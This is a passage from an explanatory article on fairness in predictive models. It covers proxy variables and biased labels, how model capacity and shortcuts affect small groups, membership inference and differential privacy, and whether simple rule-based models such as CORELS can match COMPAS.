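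Other medical models include variables that mostly measure contact with doctors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. All three are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, but none is relevant to stroke. Such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

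### Inferring a protected attribute

Leaving out postcode, race or sex won't help much if the model can infer it from other inputs. An input that carries information about a protected attribute is a *proxy variable*, but a flexible model can also infer the attribute from a combination of inputs that separately reveal nothing about it.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 minority and 1,000 majority applicants, and knows whether each lives in the town or the country and in a house or a flat. Of the minority applicants, 400 live in houses in town, 400 in flats in the country, 100 in flats in town and 100 in houses in the country. Of the majority applicants, 100 live in houses in town, 100 in flats in the country, 400 in flats in town and 400 in houses in the country. The minority makes up half of the applicants in each location and half of those in each type of home, so neither attribute alone helps to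 predict an applicant's group. But using both, anyone who guesses that people in town houses and country flats belong to the minority, and everyone else to the majority, will be right 80 per cent of the time.

Now suppose 10 per cent of each group actually default, but the bank's staff record minor arrears as defaults more often for minority borrowers, so their recorded default rate is 20 per cent. A model that only adds the effects of location and housing gives everyone a score of 15 per cent. A decision tree gives 18 per cent to people in town houses and country flats and 12 per cent to everyone else. If the bank refuses anyone who scores above 16 per cent, the additive model refuses nobody, while the tree refuses 80 per cent of the minority and 20 per cent of the majority. The tree predicts the bank's records better only because it reproduces the staff's bias.

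*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several standard datasets and found a similar pattern. Under the most severe label bias, gaps between groups were largest in the four datasets whose inputs contained strong proxies for the protected attribute. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the most severe bias made no significant difference. Where the proxies were strong, removing the inputs most closely associated with the attribute could reduce the harm.

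That remedy is wrong when the label is accurate and the groups' true risks differ. If minority borrowers in the example really defaulted at twice the majority's rate, the tree's scores would be closer to the truth for both groups. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of diabetes risk that left out race and ethnicity. The model failed to recommend screening for nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients who would have been expected to benefit, and recommended it for about 9 per cent of white patients for whom the expected costs outweighed the benefits. A flexible model that could partly infer ethnicity from other inputs might make fewer of these errors.

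A model can also rely on proxy variables because its inputs omit something relevant. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants with experience of public service succeed in a job, compared with 50 per cent of those without, and 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men have such experience. If the model's inputs omit this experience but include wording that indicates an applicant's sex, it will predict a success rate of 62 per cent for women and 58 per cent for men. An auditor who changes only the signs of sex in an application will find a four-point gap, even though the training labels were accurate. Adding public service experience to the inputs removes the gap, because sex then provides no further predictive information.

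*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives this effect for linear models. The gap is the change in each input when the auditor changes the applicant's sex, multiplied by the model's weight on that input and summed over all inputs. According to the paper, missing variables and biased labels often produce indistinguishable symptoms. An auditor who swaps names on an application can therefore find a gap without learning whether the bank or employer needs more inputs or a different label.

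### Who gained from better mortgage models?

A complex model can widen the gap between groups without inferring who belongs to them. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) try to separate two effects in American mortgage lending. One is the inference of excluded characteristics, which they call "triangulation". The other is flexibility, the ability to fit the real relationship between permitted inputs and default.

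A model's flexibility alone can favour one group. Suppose default depends only on income, in the same way for everyone, and an old model fits a straight line through three income levels.

| Income | True default rate | Straight-line estimate | Borrowers in group D | Borrowers in group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 14% | 70 | 30 |
| Middle | 4% | 8% | 20 | 80 |
| High | 4% | 2% | 10 | 90 |

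A flexible model estimates all three rates correctly. Estimated risk falls only for middle-income borrowers, who make up 20 per cent of D and 40 per cent of A. D's average estimated risk rises by 0.8 percentage points and A's falls by 0.4. The flexible model has learned nothing about group membership, and removing proxies for it would change nothing.

Fuster and colleagues compared traditional logistic regressions with machine-learning models that can fit curves and interactions. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from the switch to machine learning. To see whether triangulation (inferring race from other variables) was responsible, the researchers also included race as an input to the models. If the machine-learning model had been better mainly because it could infer race, a logistic regression that included race should have performed nearly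 as well. It didn't, so most of the improvement came from the machine-learning model's flexibility.

They then used the estimates in a simple model of a competitive credit market, where lenders charge riskier borrowers more. Machine learning widened differences in interest rates both between racial groups and within them, again mainly because of its flexibility. Banning race and its close proxies would therefore have done little to prevent the wider gap.

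It is harder to say whether the wider gap is unfair. Default is a better label than arrest, because a lender can see directly whether a borrower has paid. But mortgage records cover only people whom lenders approved, and the ability to repay may reflect discrimination. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of employers who avoid hiring disabled people and so make it harder for them to repay loans. A model that predicts these defaults correctly can still put disabled borrowers at a disadvantage because of the employers' discrimination. Giving the model more capacity wouldn't fix this, because its predictions are already correct.

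### The same answer with different meanings

Inputs can be biased as well as labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. An additive model could add a fixed amount to every woman's score, but it would then overrate the women who took no leave and probably still underrate those who did. A model that can fit interactions could treat a low total differently for women, and it could adjust more precisely if the data recorded leave.

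Self-reported medical history raises the same problem. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a family history of some disease. Their risk is 10 per cent, while everyone else's is 2 per cent. People in group A report their history correctly. In group B, families had less access to doctors, and relatives often died without a diagnosis. A quarter of the people in this group with a family history report none, and a quarter of those without a family history mistakenly report one.

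| | True risk | Additive model | Model with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reports a family history | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| A, reports none | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| B, reports a family history | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| B, reports none | 4% | 3% | 4% |

If doctors use the additive model to screen everyone with a predicted risk above 3.5 per cent, they miss the people in B who report no family history. Adding membership of B as an input makes no difference, because the two groups have the same average risk and the best fixed allowance for B is therefore zero. The other model can learn that an answer is less informative when it comes from B. An additive model would do better if people in B only under-reported their family history, since a fixed allowance could then correct part of the error.

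Movva and colleagues found that triage ratings indicated different risks in different narrow ethnic groups, which suggests that such interactions occur in real hospitals. To correct for them, a model needs data on enough members of the group and an accurate label. If doctors diagnosed only half of the cases of this disease in group B, the records would show risks of 4 and 2 per cent there instead of 8 and 4. The interaction model would learn those figures and again leave out the people in B who report no family history.

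### Detecting a biased label

An auditor can't detect bias in recorded outcomes by comparing a model's scores with those same outcomes. Suppose 20 per cent of people in one group and 10 per cent in another have a recorded arrest, and a model predicts exactly those rates. Perhaps 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second committed an offence, and police caught half of the offenders in each. Or perhaps 20 per cent of both groups committed an offence, and police caught all the offenders in the first group and half of those in the second. The records are identical, so any test that uses only the records must give the same result. Even a model that is multicalibrated on millions of subgroups may have copied the bias in the label into each one.

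The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the process that produced the label. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood-pressure readings as well as diagnoses. For policing, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the rate of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after allowing for how much people sped.

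Outside evidence can have some of the same bias. Doctors can't record a chronic condition in a patient they never see, and Black patients in the hospital study had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. The count of conditions may therefore understate how much sicker they were. Blood tests don't depend on a doctor's judgment in the same way, but only patients who get tested have results.

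If measuring the true outcome for everyone costs too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it for a smaller sample. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show which labels and variables work best. If nobody can measure the outcome, they suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for crime.

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) propose causal criteria for deciding when a proxy label is biased and examine how far it can support conclusions about fairness on the true outcome. *ProbLog4Fairness* lets engineers write such assumptions into the model. If h is the chance of the true outcome, p₋ the chance that the records miss it and p₊ the chance that they show it when it didn't happen, then the recorded rate should be

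$$h(1-p_-)+(1-h)p_+ .$$

The model estimates h, the true offending rate, and the formula converts that estimate into a predicted arrest rate that engineers can compare with the records. If the recorded arrest rate is 10 per cent and there are no false arrests, h is 20 per cent if police miss half of all offenders and 10 per cent if they miss none. Both values fit the records equally well, so engineers need another source for the rate of missed offenders.

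## When does extra capacity itself harm small groups?

A high-capacity model can do worse on a small group than a smaller model would, even when the records are accurate and contain no biased labels for it to copy. It may learn a pattern that works for nearly everyone else but not for the group, or it may fit the group's few records so closely that its predictions depend on which records happened to be collected.

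### Birds on the wrong background

A *spurious correlation* is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what makes the label correct. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs on artificial backgrounds. Most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a network can score well by using the background as a shortcut and ignoring the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and sex is the shortcut because few of the blond celebrities are men. Researchers in this field usually define a group by the label and the shortcut together, such as "waterbird on land" or "blond man".

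*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used both datasets to study *overparameterised* models, which have far more parameters than they need to fit every training example. When the team gave minority examples extra weight in training, which is the usual remedy, larger models had better average accuracy but could make more errors on the smallest groups. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on those groups. In these unweighted experiments, average accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points above accuracy on the worst group, according to *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021).

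This happens because a large model can learn the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. Suppose there are 100 training images of birds, 90 with the usual background and 10 with the wrong one. Judging by the background gives the right label only for the 90. Judging by the bird, which is often hard to see, gives the right label for 80 per cent of the images in each group. A small model can't memorise images, so it learns whichever pattern has the lower training error. A large model can reach zero error with either pattern by memorising the images that the pattern gets wrong, and training tends to favour the solution with fewer images to memorise.

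| Training method | Judging by background | Judging by bird | Pattern learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, equal weights | 10% error | 20% error | Background |
| Small model, minority images count nine times | 50% error | 20% error | Bird |
| Large model, minority images count nine times | 10 images to memorise | 20 images to memorise | Background |
| Large model, 80 majority images removed | 10 images to memorise | 4 images to memorise | Bird |

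The ninefold weight has no lasting effect on the large model, because its training errors are all zero. Memorising doesn't help it on new images, where it gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong. The small model gets 80 per cent right in both groups. Using the large model instead therefore raises average accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent but lowers minority accuracy from 80 per cent to zero.

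Sagawa and colleagues found that the harm grows with the size of the majority relative to the minority and with the clarity of the shortcut. In the example, if the bird were recognisable in 95 per cent of the images, a large model that judged by the bird would have only five images left to memorise, so it would learn the bird. They also found that removing majority examples reduced errors in the group with the highest error rate far more than giving minority examples extra weight.

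### Larger networks that did no harm

Pham and colleagues tested plain training more widely, using several families of image and language networks. Larger networks never did noticeably worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network pretrained on other images made about 18 per cent fewer errors on the worst group than an 18-layer one. Larger pretrained networks also did better on the worst group in a language dataset, but size made little difference on CelebA or for networks without pretraining.

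These results are compatible with the earlier ones. With plain training, small networks are already inaccurate on the minority, so extra capacity can't make them much worse. Pretraining may help because it makes the bird easier to recognise, the same change that kept the large model from failing in the example.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of a network's size depends on how engineers balance the training data. They balanced the labels (as many blond as non-blond people, for instance), which doesn't require knowing anyone's group. With a suitable balancing method, using larger pretrained networks raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points when the networks fitted all their training data, and by up to 40 points when they didn't. With no balancing or the wrong method, larger networks did no better than smaller ones,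 or did worse.

Theoretical results are mixed too. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), Maity, Roy and colleagues studied two groups that have the same mix of inputs but differ in how those inputs relate to the outcome. They concluded that overparameterisation always improves predictions for the minority in a simplified neural network, but could make them worse in ordinary linear regression. Their set-up contains no shortcut, so it doesn't cover cases like Waterbirds.

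### Why the shortcut comes first

Shortcuts are especially dangerous when the correct rule is an interaction. In the gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues, only Black men and white women are accepted, so neither race nor sex alone predicts the decision. Suppose a network has to learn this rule, and a third attribute, such as postcode, happens to match the right answer for nearly everyone. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that if the exceptions are rare enough, a two-layer network becomes almost perfectly accurate for the majority and almost always wrong for the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the interaction without the shortcut.

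The network learns the shortcut first because a single attribute is simpler than a combination of two. Once the shortcut classifies most people correctly and confidently, the remaining error on them is too small to make the network learn anything else, and the exceptions are too few to do so. A simple additive model would also misclassify the exceptions, but the network could have learned the right rule.

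The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the interaction, though it also kept the shortcut.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that engineers use to stop a model fitting noise, can make the model rely more on a shortcut. Suppose an outcome depends only on income, and local house prices have a correlation of 0.8 with income. Both inputs are on the same scale, and data are unlimited.

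| Penalty | Weight on income | Weight on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The penalty applies to squared weights, so it is smaller when weight is spread across two correlated inputs than when it is all on one. A very strong penalty makes both weights small, but it also leaves the model with almost no predictive power.

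High capacity can have the same effect without a deliberate penalty. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved that very wide networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values make nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty, even if the engineer sets the network's penalty to zero. They also proved that, for linear regression with enough data, the penalty with the best overall accuracy falls in a range where a stronger penalty would increase reliance on the shortcut. An engineer who tunes a model for overall accuracy will therefore accept some reliance on the shortcut, which helps as long as new cases resemble the old ones but hurts the people for whom the shortcut is wrong.

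### Two shortcuts at once

The broadest test so far covers 194 public models that match images with text. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, measured ordinary image recognition and worst-group accuracy on two datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, which both suggest whether a car is a city or a country type. The hardest cases include a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The models had no extra training on these tasks, so any shortcuts came from the images and captions they had learned from.

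The first two rows of the table are rank correlations. A value of 1 means that ordering the models by size (or amount of data) also orders them by accuracy, and 0 means no relationship. The last row compares models that differ only in size.

| | Ordinary recognition | One shortcut | Two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
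| Average change in accuracy with a larger model (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Model size no longer predicted worst-group accuracy when two shortcuts acted together. Larger models lost 4.2 points on average, but they did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average doesn't show that they are reliably worse. Still, an engineer can't expect a larger model to fix poor worst-group accuracy. Tan and colleagues' smaller benchmark of model size also found mixed results.

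The quality of the training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the averages cover different types of model, which may explain part of the gap. When the type of model was held fixed, models trained on larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to do better.

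As of 2026, the claim that larger models harm minorities holds only under particular training methods. The opposite claim, that larger models fix the problem, does not hold in general either.

### A few dozen older women

Capacity can also hurt a small group when there is no shortcut. Suppose 40 of the bank's past borrowers were older women, each with a true default risk of 5 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 10 per cent. A rule that gives every older woman the group's past default rate as her score will wrongly refuse them if at least five of the 40 defaulted. The chance of that is about 5 per cent.

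Suppose a decision tree splits the 40 women into eight types of five. A single default gives a type a score of 20 per cent, so the bank refuses every later applicant of that type. Each type has a 23 per cent chance of at least one default. If the bank trained two such trees on separate samples of borrowers, they would give different decisions for a given older woman 35 per cent of the time. In a group of 4,000 with the same risk, each type would contain 500 people, and the two trees would almost always give the same decision.

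The tree's extra detail is useless here because all the women have the same risk. If their true risks ranged from 5 to 22 per cent, the single score would be unfair to those at lowest risk. Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, reduces the instability but can't supply the missing information.

Equally accurate models trained on the same records can also disagree about a person, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun showed that models predicting reoffending from the same records can be almost equally accurate but give conflicting predictions about the same defendants. A defendant's result can therefore depend on which model an engineer happened to pick. They studied linear models, so the problem can arise without high capacity.

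It is less clear that small groups bear more of this arbitrariness. The calculation above gives a reason to expect it when a model fits a small group separately. But A. Feder Cooper and colleagues trained many models on resampled versions of standard fairness datasets and found little unfairness in most of the datasets once they took arbitrary predictions into account. They mostly compared broad groups, such as men and women, so their results don't settle the question for groups defined by several attributes.

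The evidence is clearer that models with similar overall accuracy can perform very differently on one group. Three of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested scored between 83 and 85 per cent on ordinary image recognition, but 31, 74 and 86 per cent on the worst UrbanCars group.

### Who was in the training data?

A model that memorises rare records may also expose the people in them. In a *membership inference attack*, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients at an addiction clinic, a correct guess reveals that the person was a patient there.

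In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) adapted a strong version of this attack to subgroups. The attacker trains stand-in models, some with a person's record and some without it, then checks which set's confidence about that person more closely resembles the target model's. Comparing each person only with members of the same subgroup shows which subgroups are most exposed. Risk is measured as the average of the attacker's success rates for people in the training data and people outside it. If the attacker correctly identifies 80 per cent of those in the data and 60 per cent of those outside it, the risk is 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

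Suleymanov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which under-represented groups were often easier to attack. In their own tests, the effect of fairness methods on exposure depended on the model type, the subgroup's size and the method. More capacity should generally make such attacks easier because it lets a model memorise more, but a large model that doesn't memorise may reveal little.

The standard defence is *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. It reliably reduced exposure in these tests, but it also lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing for some groups, often under-represented ones, while accuracy for others stayed acceptable. A small group's pattern rests on few records, so the noise that masks each record can also obscure the pattern.

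### Rebalancing the data

The easiest remedies change how much each existing record counts, by repeating rare cases in training, giving them more weight or removing common cases. LaBonte and colleagues compared these methods for balancing labels. On CelebA and a dataset of online comments, repeating or reweighting examples with the rarer label helped at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued and ended up no better than without balancing. They think the networks overfitted to the few minority examples, which training repeated many times. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse, but the engineer has to know when to stop.

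Removing common cases worked best on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy reached 74.1 per cent, but it discarded about 70 per cent of the training images. Removal did harm on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in that dataset, so balancing the labels meant removing more than two-thirds of the landbirds, including most of the rare ones photographed on water. A mixture of removal and repetition raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 81.1 per cent, slightly above the 79.9 per cent for repetition alone.

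Group DRO, the worst-group training method that Aslam and colleagues tried on face classifiers, goes further by focusing on the group with the highest error. It generally did better than plain training in the experiments by Pham and colleagues, but it needs a group label for every training record. It also works much better with strong regularisation, which stops a large model from memorising all the training data, so the worst group still has training errors for the method to reduce.

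Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower *precision*, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 10 of 100 women have a disease, and a model flags five of them along with five healthy women. Its accuracy is 50 per cent for sick women and 94 per cent for healthy women. After worst-group training, it flags nine sick women and 21 healthy ones. The lower of the two accuracies has risen from 50 per cent (for sick women) to 77 per cent (for healthy women), but precision has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. Nadis reports in *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment* that a team at MIT found this kind of trade-off when it tested 20 methods on a dozen datasets. None of the methods helped with groups that were missing from the training data.

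### When more data from a group helps

Collecting more records from a group that has too few is expensive when the group is rare, and it may not help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already learned a task, using datasets of a fixed size and varying one group's share from zero to 100 per cent. A model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when its further training included no images from that source.

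The usual explanations didn't predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Patients with support devices, such as tubes, made up less than 20 per cent of the original X-ray data, but increasing their share didn't improve their results. Groups with poor initial results or an uneven mix of sick and healthy people didn't reliably benefit either.

Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor of how much the mix of groups in the training data affects the difference in their accuracy. It is the distance between the groups in the model's embeddings, its internal representations of images or text. They hypothesize that what the model learns from one group carries over to another when their embeddings overlap, so groups that lie far apart each need their own data. They proved part of this hypothesis for models in which only the last layer changes. In these models, changing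 the mix can't greatly change the difference in accuracy between two groups that have the same label and nearly identical embeddings. The evidence that distance causes the sensitivity to the mix is still preliminary. But measuring the distance is much cheaper than collecting thousands of X-rays, so a hospital can do it first.

### Worst-group training without a list of groups

All the methods that use group labels require someone to decide which groups matter. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ROME, a method that finds groups during training. One network uses protected attributes, such as age and sex, to assign each person partly to several groups. A separate network for each group then makes a prediction from the other inputs, and the person's final prediction is a weighted average of these predictions.

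Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{average}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{worst}},$$

where the first loss covers everyone and the second covers the group with the highest loss. Suppose one model has an average loss of 4.0 and a worst-group loss of 10, while another has losses of 4.3 and 6. With α at 0.1, the totals are 4.6 and 4.47, so training favours the second model, which gives up a little average accuracy to help the worst group.

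ROME improved predictions for the worst group on three real datasets while keeping overall accuracy competitive. Liu and colleagues tested it on combinations of attributes that they hadn't given it as groups, so this was a fair test of whether it can help unlisted groups. But an engineer still has to choose the number of groups, and the model may not assign a very small group its own. Protected attributes also affect predictions through the group assignments, even though the prediction networks never receive them directly. A bank would need legal advice before using such a model for lending.

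### Would more capacity help the older women?

The bank can estimate roughly how much data it needs to justify a separate default rate for each type of older woman. Suppose about 10 per cent of older women default, and the rate for each type typically differs from that average by five percentage points. Using the average for every type adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared error. Estimating each type's rate separately from n people adds about 0.1 × 0.9/n, which is smaller only if n is above 36. If the types differ from the average by only two points, the bank needs more than 225 women of each type. With less data, a flexible model will do better than the average only if it can learn about older women from other applicants, which is more likely if its embeddings place the two groups close together.

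Even with plenty of data, a large model can misjudge a small group if it learns a strong shortcut that doesn't work for that group. A short time in the current job may predict default for most applicants but mean little for a woman who has returned to work after retiring. If such women are rare, a large model may learn the general pattern, memorise the exceptions, and then misjudge the next woman like them. Giving their records extra weight should work better if regularisation is strong enough to prevent memorisation, but weaker regularisation could increase reliance on the shortcut. The bank would therefore have to try several model sizes and regularisation strengths, train each version more than once, and compare the results on held-back records of older women. If it has only 40 such records in total, the comparison will be too noisy to identify the best model.

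## Can a simple model be as fair and easier to check?

A bank that can't tell which of several models treats older women best might sensibly pick the one that is easiest to check. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if a company keeps it secret. Companies often pair a black box with an explanation, a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

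Rudin objects that a simple model used to explain a black box can't be fully accurate, because one that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If the explanation matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that it is wrong. An explanation can also match the black box's answers while relying on different facts. For example, if a black box uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, the explanation might be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are Black", even though the black box doesn't use race.

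Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can follow directly. She argues that such models usually aren't much less accurate on tables of meaningful features, such as loan or court records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, so her argument is weaker for images such as the knee X-rays.

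### Three rules that match COMPAS

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. An algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
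4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of people it misclassifies plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Mathematical bounds let the algorithm skip most possible lists and still prove that it has found the best one.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested the method on 6,907 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference much smaller than the variation between test samples. Eight other methods, including random forests, did no better. None of these figures is impressive, because predicting that no defendant would be charged with a new crime is right 54 per cent of the time.

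Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got a similar result with a linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was 67 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the two-feature model had almost the same bias as COMPAS.

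Matching COMPAS on bias is a low standard. ProPublica's figures, reprinted in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), show that COMPAS labelled 44.9 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of the white defendants who did not. The CORELS lists also had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. None of the lists used race, even in the one test where it was available. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6).

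Simplifying the model therefore left the racial gap in place but made its source easy to see. Anyone can argue about whether prior offences, which partly reflect where police patrol, should count so heavily. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* says it is unclear whether the lists are fair and claims only that people can debate them more easily.

Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one, compared with 3 per cent for a rule that needs three facts. Because the workings of COMPAS are secret, a judge may also not know that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

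Defendants can't check a secret formula either. In *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a COMPAS report. Loomis could not inspect the algorithm's logic. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required a written disclaimer on future reports.

### What a tie in accuracy can hide

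These comparisons count how often a yes-or-no prediction is right, which can conceal the value of extra information. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) replicated Dressel and Farid's comparison, then used other records to give a model ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The share of correct predictions hardly changed. Few people in those records had an estimated risk above 50 per cent, so the model predicted "no reoffending" for nearly everyone, with or without the extra facts. But the extra facts did help it rank people by risk.

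The bank would make the same mistake if it compared its models at a 50 per cent threshold. All four boxes in its two-variable rule have default rates of 25 per cent or less, so the rule would predict that everyone will repay. A 300-feature model might well do the same and appear no better. At the bank's real threshold of 10 per cent, the two models classify the 63-year-old who has always paid her rent differently.

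Simplifying a model can also preserve its rankings. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 cases in which judges decided whether to release a defendant or set bail. They built a checklist from two facts, age and the number of missed court dates. Defendants aged 18 to 20 get eight points, and those aged 31 to 50 get two. Missing one court date adds six points, and missing two adds eight. The rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 19-year-old who has missed one date has 14 points and must post bail, while a 45-year-old with the same record has eight and is released.

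Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84 per cent of defendants, compared with 69 per cent under the judges, while the share who missed court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. A random forest with 64 features did almost exactly as well. These estimates depend on a statistical model for defendants whom the judges treated differently than the rule would have. To make such a checklist for other problems, an analyst selects a few features, fits a regression and rounds the weights to whole numbers.

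Jung and colleagues tested simple rules on 22 other datasets using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. Rules with up to five features had an average AUC of 87 per cent, about the same as logistic regression with every feature but slightly below the random forest's 92 per cent.

They explain the small loss by treating a simple rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise. If the full model has an AUC of A, the rule's is

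$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ compares the variance of the noise with the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. In the 22 datasets γ averaged 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 90 per cent to about 88.

This formula does not rule out bias against a small subgroup. It assumes that the errors average out to zero, but the facts that a rule drops may all shift the predicted risk for older women in the same direction. If older women are 4 per cent of applicants, a rule can overstate the risk of every one of them with little effect on the overall AUC. The "full" model used to estimate γ was also a logistic regression, so the estimate leaves out any interactions that such a model misses.

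Jung and colleagues say their rules are more equitable than judges' decisions, as well as more efficient. A fixed rule removes differences between judges, some of whom released more than 90 per cent of defendants while others released only half. But they report no results by race or sex.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han, Rudin and colleagues, 2020) provides the most thorough check by group. The team compared readable models with black boxes on records from Florida and Kentucky, for six types of crime over two periods. The black boxes were not significantly better on any of the 12 tasks. The team then checked two readable models in Kentucky for calibration and for ranking within each group. Both approximately passed for Black and white defendants and for men and women, but the results were less consistent for people whose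 race was recorded as "Other".

| Study | Simple model | Compared with | Groups measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* | Short rule list | COMPAS and eight other methods | Black and white defendants |
| Dressel and Farid | Two-feature linear model | COMPAS | Black and white defendants |
| Jung and colleagues | Two-feature checklist | Random forest with 64 features | None |
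| Wang and colleagues | Several readable models | Black boxes, COMPAS and another official score | Race and sex, separately |

None of these studies tested subgroups defined by several attributes, such as young Black men. They show that simple models can match complex ones overall and, in some tests, for broad groups. Researchers could test such subgroups with little extra work, since the Florida records are public and Cherian and Candès have already used them to audit COMPAS for combinations of race, gender and age.

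### Reading a rule and measuring its results

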